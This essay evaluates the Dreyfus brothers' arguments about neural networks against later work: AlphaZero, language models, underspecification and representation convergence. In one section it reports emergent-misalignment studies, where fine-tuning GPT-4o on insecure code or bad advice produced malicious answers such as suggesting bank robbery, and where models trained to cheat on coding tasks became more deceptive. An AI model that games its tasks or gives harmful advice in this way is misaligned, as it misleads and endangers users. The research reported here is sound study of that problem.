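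This is a good objection to strict limits, but a designer can make some patterns easier to learn without ruling out the others. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small detectors across a whole image. This inclines it towards edges and shapes and away from overall brightness, whether the image shows a tank or a cat. That preference is far less than a theory of tanks, and the network still has to learn from examples what tanks look like.

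Researchers can also check how a network generalizes by testing it on cases held back from training. The brothers suspected that the few success stories of the time came from training many networks and publicizing the one that did best on the test. A top score found this way can be due to chance. A network that answers at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten yes-or-no test cases right, but among 1,000 such networks there is about a 62% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. Researchers usually address this by testing the chosen network again on cases that were not used to choose it.

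### Why do experts agree?

The brothers also thought it was hard to explain why human experts agree if they learn only from cases, as these networks do. No two experts have seen the same cases in the same order, yet they tend to respond alike to a given situation. If learning only associated situations with responses, and the details of training affected the result as much as the brothers believed, experts should disagree much more.

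The brothers gave no figures for how often experts agree. Experts might agree because people have similar brains, or because results in their domain lead them to similar choices. A chess player who habitually prefers bad moves, for example, will lose and has a reason to change. The brothers favoured a third explanation, that experts were taught similar things when they were beginners.

### Brains, bodies and culture

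In 1988 the brothers suggested that "perhaps" a network must resemble the human brain in size, architecture and starting connections to generalize as people do. When they told the tank story in 1992, they left out the "perhaps", although they had no new evidence.

The 1988 essay sets further requirements for a network that learns from its own experience, without a trainer to specify the right answers. Such a network must distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. The brothers concluded that this would require human needs, desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that can be injured. Following Heidegger, they also held that people pick up their goals from a culture. If intelligence belongs to a whole organism living in a cultural world, they concluded, networks had "a very long way to go".

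In *Two Approaches to Artificial Intelligence*, a student essay from Denison University, Gracilla (1993) objects that this argument differs from the one against symbolic AI. That argument concerned rules and representations, so it does not apply to networks. Gracilla accepts that nobody can build understanding out of meaningless elements, but denies that understanding therefore depends on an entire human culture. The brothers' point is more convincing if it concerns *humanlike* judgement. A system that has never been hurt might well misjudge what people find dangerous. But a trainer can supply some of that judgement in the examples, and the brothers made an exception for chess, so they did not think every skill needs a body.

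### Rules-first training

The brothers' remedy was to have a network learn in the order they thought people do. Networks at the time started with random connections and learned only from cases. Under their proposal, a network would first acquire a beginner's concepts and rules, and then learn from a large number of cases. The rules would gradually stop describing what the network did, but would still affect how it generalized.

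In the example with ten features, suppose two networks both start with the rule "act whenever feature 3 is present", then adjust to the exceptions among the 1,000 labelled situations. They will probably agree on most of the other 24, because both will still follow the original rule where training has not changed it. A shared starting rule would also explain why experts with similar training agree. Such a rule brings back a rough theory of the domain, but only as a starting point.

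The brothers did not know how to build such a network. Existing programs that followed a beginner's rules were symbolic, and nobody knew how neurons support conceptual thinking. Chess players learn concepts such as a weak king's side from examples, so the designer would also have to model how such concepts emerge from experience. The network could not simply start with rules, because it would need a good deal of experience before it could understand them. The brothers saw little hope in the shortcut of assigning one unit to each concept.

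### What others thought at the time

Some of the brothers' contemporaries had different worries. In *The Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argues that thoughts must be built from parts. As the editors summarize his view in *Does connectionism provide a new paradigm for AI?* (1990), anyone who believes "A and B" must also believe A and believe B, and a network's architecture does not generally guarantee this. *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* gives another of his examples, that someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". A symbolic program can do this by rearranging the same three symbols, while a network might learn one sentence without the other. In a separate paper, Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the standard arguments for connectionism make sense only if networks implement a symbolic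 system. The brothers would have seen that as a return to the approach that had failed.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky was more hopeful. In *Connectionism and the foundations of AI* (1990), his chapter in the same book, he described intelligence as emerging from many simple processors, none of them intelligent. He agreed with the brothers that a network's units need not stand for everyday concepts. But in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he held that the units' activity represents finer features below the level of conscious thought, and he expected to find formal principles at that level. The brothers doubted that such features were stable enough to support a theory. Smolensky himself had written in *Connectionist AI, Symbolic AI, and the Brain* (1987) that it was "still unclear whether the approach will succeed".

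Yorick Wilks, one of the book's editors, thought the question was still undecided. In *Some comments on Smolensky and Fodor* (1990), he thanks Smolensky for not basing his case on similarities to the brain, because nobody could assess them scientifically. This is also a fair criticism of the brothers, who never said how closely a network would have to resemble a brain or how anyone could tell.

The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1988), in *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, treated neural networks as the latest fashion after the disappointment of expert systems. He noted that networks had already had one boom in the early 1960s, and that researchers who remembered it were less excited than the new converts. He expected faster computers to make networks more useful this time, but doubted that intelligence had a single key. He thought it was a vast collection of simpler processes, which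 researchers would have to work out one by one. The brothers shared his caution about networks, but their holism gave them little reason to expect that researchers could divide intelligence into simpler processes and study each separately.

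## How has their judgement of neural networks held up?

The Dreyfus brothers were right that neural networks might master isolated domains, though the best-known success did not use the beginner's rules they had recommended. They were far too pessimistic about general ability. Their worries about generalization have held up better, because a network can still respond to new cases in ways its trainers did not expect.

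### Learning chess without human strategy

Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) describes Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which learned without a teacher by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself and reached the level of a good tournament player. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards that follow. Hubert, who wrote this part of the book with Stuart's help, called the method "a small step in the right direction". But he thought substantial progress towards such brain-inspired AI "highly unlikely" in the foreseeable future, and suspected that backgammon might not require accurate generalization.

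Chess does require it, and in 2017 the company DeepMind applied reinforcement learning to chess with a program called AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero's network started with random connection strengths. The designers supplied the rules of chess, a grid-shaped input to match the board, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on game length. They gave it no piece values, openings or human games.

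For any position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move in training, the program ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, concentrating on moves that looked promising or that it had rarely tried. These simulations produced better move probabilities than the network alone. Training then moved the network's probabilities towards the improved ones, and its estimate towards the actual result. For example, if the network gave a move a probability of 10%, the simulations gave it 40%, and the player won from a position the network had estimated at 0.2, training would move the 10% towards 40% and the 0.2 towards 1.

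AlphaZero trained for nine hours and 44 million games on more than 5,000 specialized processors. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 28 and drawing the other 72.

AlphaZero is strong evidence that a network can reach expert level in chess without first being taught a beginner's rules. It didn't need human examples either. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, notes that DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo learned Go from databases of human games. AlphaZero overtook one version of AlphaGo after eight hours of training. But no person could play the 44 million games of chess that AlphaZero played in training, so a beginner's rules may still help to explain how people learn from far fewer.

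AlphaZero is weaker evidence for the brothers' picture of the expert who simply sees the right move, because it examined about 80,000 positions a second, though this was far fewer than Stockfish's 70 million. Later networks come closer to that picture. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes one that reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people without searching ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines another, from the open-source Leela Chess Zero project, that also plays at grandmaster level without search. But both learned from the results of search. The first trained on 15 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, and the second on games in which it did look ahead. An immediate response can therefore be expert, but learning to produce it may have taken a great deal of calculation.

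Stuart Dreyfus later adopted a theory of human intuition that resembles this kind of learning. In the 1986 book, the brothers had guessed that the brain might store a library of remembered situations. Stuart Dreyfus (2010), in *Neuroscience and operations research*, recounts how they gave up that idea, and writes that "actor-critic" learning seems to explain what they had called intuitive expertise. In this theory, one part of the brain (the critic) estimates the future reward from each situation, and another (the actor) chooses what to do. If a chess player values a position at 0.5 and the next one at 0.7, with no reward in between, the move has turned out 0.2 better than expected. The critic then raises its estimate of the first position, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the move.

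The mathematics comes from dynamic programming, Stuart's field. In this theory the learner starts with little or no knowledge of the right actions, which fits AlphaZero better than the brothers' 1992 proposal did. The main difference is that AlphaZero looks ahead using a model of its world, the rules of chess, while the learner in Stuart's theory needs no model.

### General ability

The brothers' doubts about general intelligence have held up less well. In 1992 Hubert thought a learning device "sufficiently like us to act and learn in our world" was at least as unlikely as the success of symbolic AI. Language models have made this forecast outdated. These neural networks first learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and are then trained to answer questions and carry out tasks.

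Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines, gives some idea of the range of neural networks. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

Forecasting tests the brothers' argument better than exam questions do, because exam questions have settled answers and usually contain the information needed to solve them. A forecaster has to decide which of countless facts matter. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 their lead had been about 20 points.

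In 1992 Hubert explained why he thought judging relevance would be hard for a machine, using the example of a baseball manager deciding whether to send in a substitute batter. The substitute has the lower average overall, a higher one in day games, and a lower one against left-handed pitchers. It is a day game and the pitcher is left-handed. More statistics won't help unless the manager can see which ones matter here. A program could gather statistics on every combination of features, but the number of combinations grows very fast. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

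Hubert thought the brain might cope with the number of combinations because it has hundreds of trillions of adjustable connections, far more than any foreseeable computer could imitate. Language models have fewer connections, and they don't keep a separate record for each combination. Training adjusts the same connections on a vast range of examples, so what a network learns from one combination can affect its response to others. The number of combinations was a real obstacle for the methods Hubert discussed, but not a general limit on networks.

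He also wrote that networks cannot recognize when what they have learned is inappropriate. This is still a problem, but its size varies greatly between models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it fails to answer a factual question correctly. It reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026), and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026). The gap suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem without switching to a different kind of system.

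### Culture without a body

The brothers thought a network would need human socialization to generalize as people do. Language models get some of this indirectly, from text. People have written about how they make promises, what embarrasses them and what they find dangerous, and a network has to learn many of these patterns to predict their writing well. The brothers were therefore right that exposure to human culture would matter, but they did not expect text to provide so much of it.

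The culture in the text includes things developers would rather leave out. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied features that make harmful behaviour more likely in four language models. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

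The rules of a game determine who wins, but the brothers thought that in everyday life a network couldn't tell good outcomes from bad without human needs and emotions. Developers now partly avoid this problem by asking people, who have those needs and emotions, to compare a model's answers. They then train a second network to predict which answers people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward when training the model.

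In the brothers' defence, language models do depend on bodies indirectly, because people with bodies wrote their training text and judged their answers. This may explain why the models' judgement is as humanlike as it is. But the brothers had argued that the learning system *itself* would need a humanlike body, and for writing, mathematics and forecasting it evidently doesn't. Success in these fields is much weaker evidence about carpentry or nursing, where a large part of the skill is physical.

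### Do different networks generalize alike?

The tank story the brothers told was probably a legend, but researchers have since found real cases like it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a network that relied heavily on surgical ink to diagnose skin lesions. Doctors had drawn on the lesions they thought were cancerous, so ink predicted cancer in the training images.

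The ink would have helped any network classify those training images. D'Amour and colleagues focused more on the brothers' other worry, that networks which give the same answers on their training cases might give different answers on new ones. They trained networks that differed only in arbitrary details, such as the random number that sets the starting connection strengths. The networks did equally well on held-back cases from the same source as the training data. The researchers then ran stress tests, such as altering the images or breaking down the results by group. In every application they studied, including medical imaging, language and health records, some networks did much better than others on these tests, and the researchers could not tell which from the ordinary test scores.

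This supports the brothers, but they also wrote that such networks could end up "differing completely" on new inputs. Accurate networks can't differ completely on ordinary cases. If two networks each give the right answer in 95% of new cases, both are right in at least 90% of them. The divergence that D'Amour and colleagues found appears when conditions change.

Since 2024, researchers have debated whether neural networks become more alike as they become more capable. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, as described in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), is that larger networks represent things in increasingly similar ways, even when some learn from images and others from text. This suggests that they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. One way to check is to compare the ten photographs that each of two networks represents as most similar to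 a given photograph. If six appear on both lists, the overlap is 60%.

The evidence that neural networks converge on similar representations depends on how similarity is measured. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) concludes that networks increasingly match in which items they place close together, but not in the overall arrangement of distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds that better performance goes with greater similarity only when similarity is measured by close neighbours. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) concludes that some convergence "can sometimes be found" between models trained for similar tasks.

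The same paper discusses two possible reasons for this agreement between networks. Common training methods may favour simple solutions, and fewer solutions work for many tasks at once than for one. Either would weaken the brothers' argument from the number of adjustable connections, because training might reach some settings that fit the examples more often than others. This work does not overturn the findings from 2020, because two networks that treat the same photographs as similar can still respond differently to an unusual one.

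### Bad car advice and bank robbery

In a 2025 experiment, a neural network grouped cases differently from the people who trained it. Betley and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. They trained separate copies of the model on each kind of answer and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. Copies trained on correct answers behaved normally, but those trained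 on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, slightly more so when the errors were subtle. When a user wanted money quickly, a copy trained only on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a network's activity into about 2.1 million features, and looked for those that had become more active after the training. The feature with the strongest effect was one they named "toxic persona". Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained copies.

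*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a common explanation, which is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of character from the text they are first trained on, and insecure code is more typical of a malicious character than of a competent assistant. The trainers' category was "insecure code", but the network learned one closer to "things a villain would do". Both categories fit all 6,000 examples, which is the ambiguity the brothers described.

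But their explanation for such mistakes fits this case less well. They expected a network to generalize strangely because it lacked human socialization. Here the network used a familiar human idea, that someone who deliberately gives harmful advice about one thing is probably untrustworthy about others. The remedy was also much simpler than building a network like a brain, since about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. And not all bad training had such broad effects. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned.

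### Is there a theory inside the network?

In a note to his 1992 book, Hubert withdrew the brothers' 1988 argument that a network whose features change with each correction contains no theory. He wrote that the argument "begs the question", because a network that had found the right theory would need no more corrections.

Hubert proposed a better test, which was to train networks with different starting connection strengths on the same examples and see whether they all developed the same higher-level features. If chess networks always did, they could be said to have found the theory of chess that symbolic AI had been looking for. In the most thorough search at the time, researchers had found no such consistent features in NETtalk, a network that learned to read text aloud. Hubert took this as support for the view that skill requires no theory.

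By contrast, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that simple formulas could recover many human chess concepts from the activity of AlphaZero's units, often more accurately than from the board position alone. When they repeated the analysis on a second training run, the concepts developed in a very similar way.

Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluations depended mainly on material, and king safety and mobility became important only later. This resembles the order in the brothers' skill model, though nobody taught AlphaZero that way. The nature of chess may cause learners to pick up concepts in a similar order, which would help explain why experts agree even if they had different teachers.

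By Hubert's test, AlphaZero seems to have found at least part of a theory of chess. However, the formulas recover the concepts incompletely, and while they show that the information is present in the network, they don't show that the network uses it to choose moves. Some of what AlphaZero learned may not be part of human chess theory. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) identifies concepts in AlphaZero that do not appear in human games. Four leading grandmasters studied examples to see whether people could understand and apply these concepts. Hubert had allowed for this in 1992, when he wrote that unfamiliar features could still form a theory.

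A theory in the brothers' sense requires both features and rules relating them, and nobody has a full set of such rules for language models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that his team is moving away from that goal. Translating parts of a model's activity into ordinary language is going better. The difficulty of a complete account is compatible with the brothers' view that there is no theory to find, but also with there being a theory too large for people to work out. Their argument about everyday knowledge also failed to rule out the second possibility.

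### Recent verdicts on Hubert Dreyfus

Some critics think Hubert was too friendly to neural networks. In *Dreyfus on AI*, Michael Sharkey (2023) draws on the Catholic philosopher Bernard Lonergan, for whom understanding is a conscious act of insight. Sharkey agrees with most of Hubert's case against symbolic AI, but thinks Hubert paid too little attention to consciousness and so became willing to reduce intelligence to electrical events. The brothers' forecast was about performance, but this objection is about what intelligence is, so a network's performance in chess or forecasting can't settle it either way.

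Sharkey also shows that Hubert remained cautious. In a 2007 paper on Heidegger-inspired AI, Hubert was attracted to the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how a rabbit's brain learns which smells matter. But he thought a model of the brain would not be enough, and that programmers would also need a model of how people's particular bodies and surroundings make things significant to them. He still believed this fifteen years after the brothers' 1992 article, and it is the requirement that language models have done most to undermine.

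Others think the faults of current systems support his view. In 2024, Schuering and Schmid argued in *What Can Computers Do Now?* that recent advances had not completely disproved him. They cited faulty training data, models that state falsehoods, and the idea that such systems predict what to do without knowing what they are doing. The first two are real faults, though people also learn from bad information and make things up. The third would count against a system however well it performed, so we can't use it to judge whether his predictions came true.

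Schuering and Schmid also describe Hubert as arguing that AI would never have common sense. His position in 1992 was more careful. He wrote that symbolic AI had failed but that nobody had proved it impossible, and he thought people could in principle understand the brain's mechanisms and build artificial intelligence for restricted domains. He expected progress to be slow because nobody knew how the brain judges relevance. Researchers still don't fully know, but they were able to develop language models without knowing.
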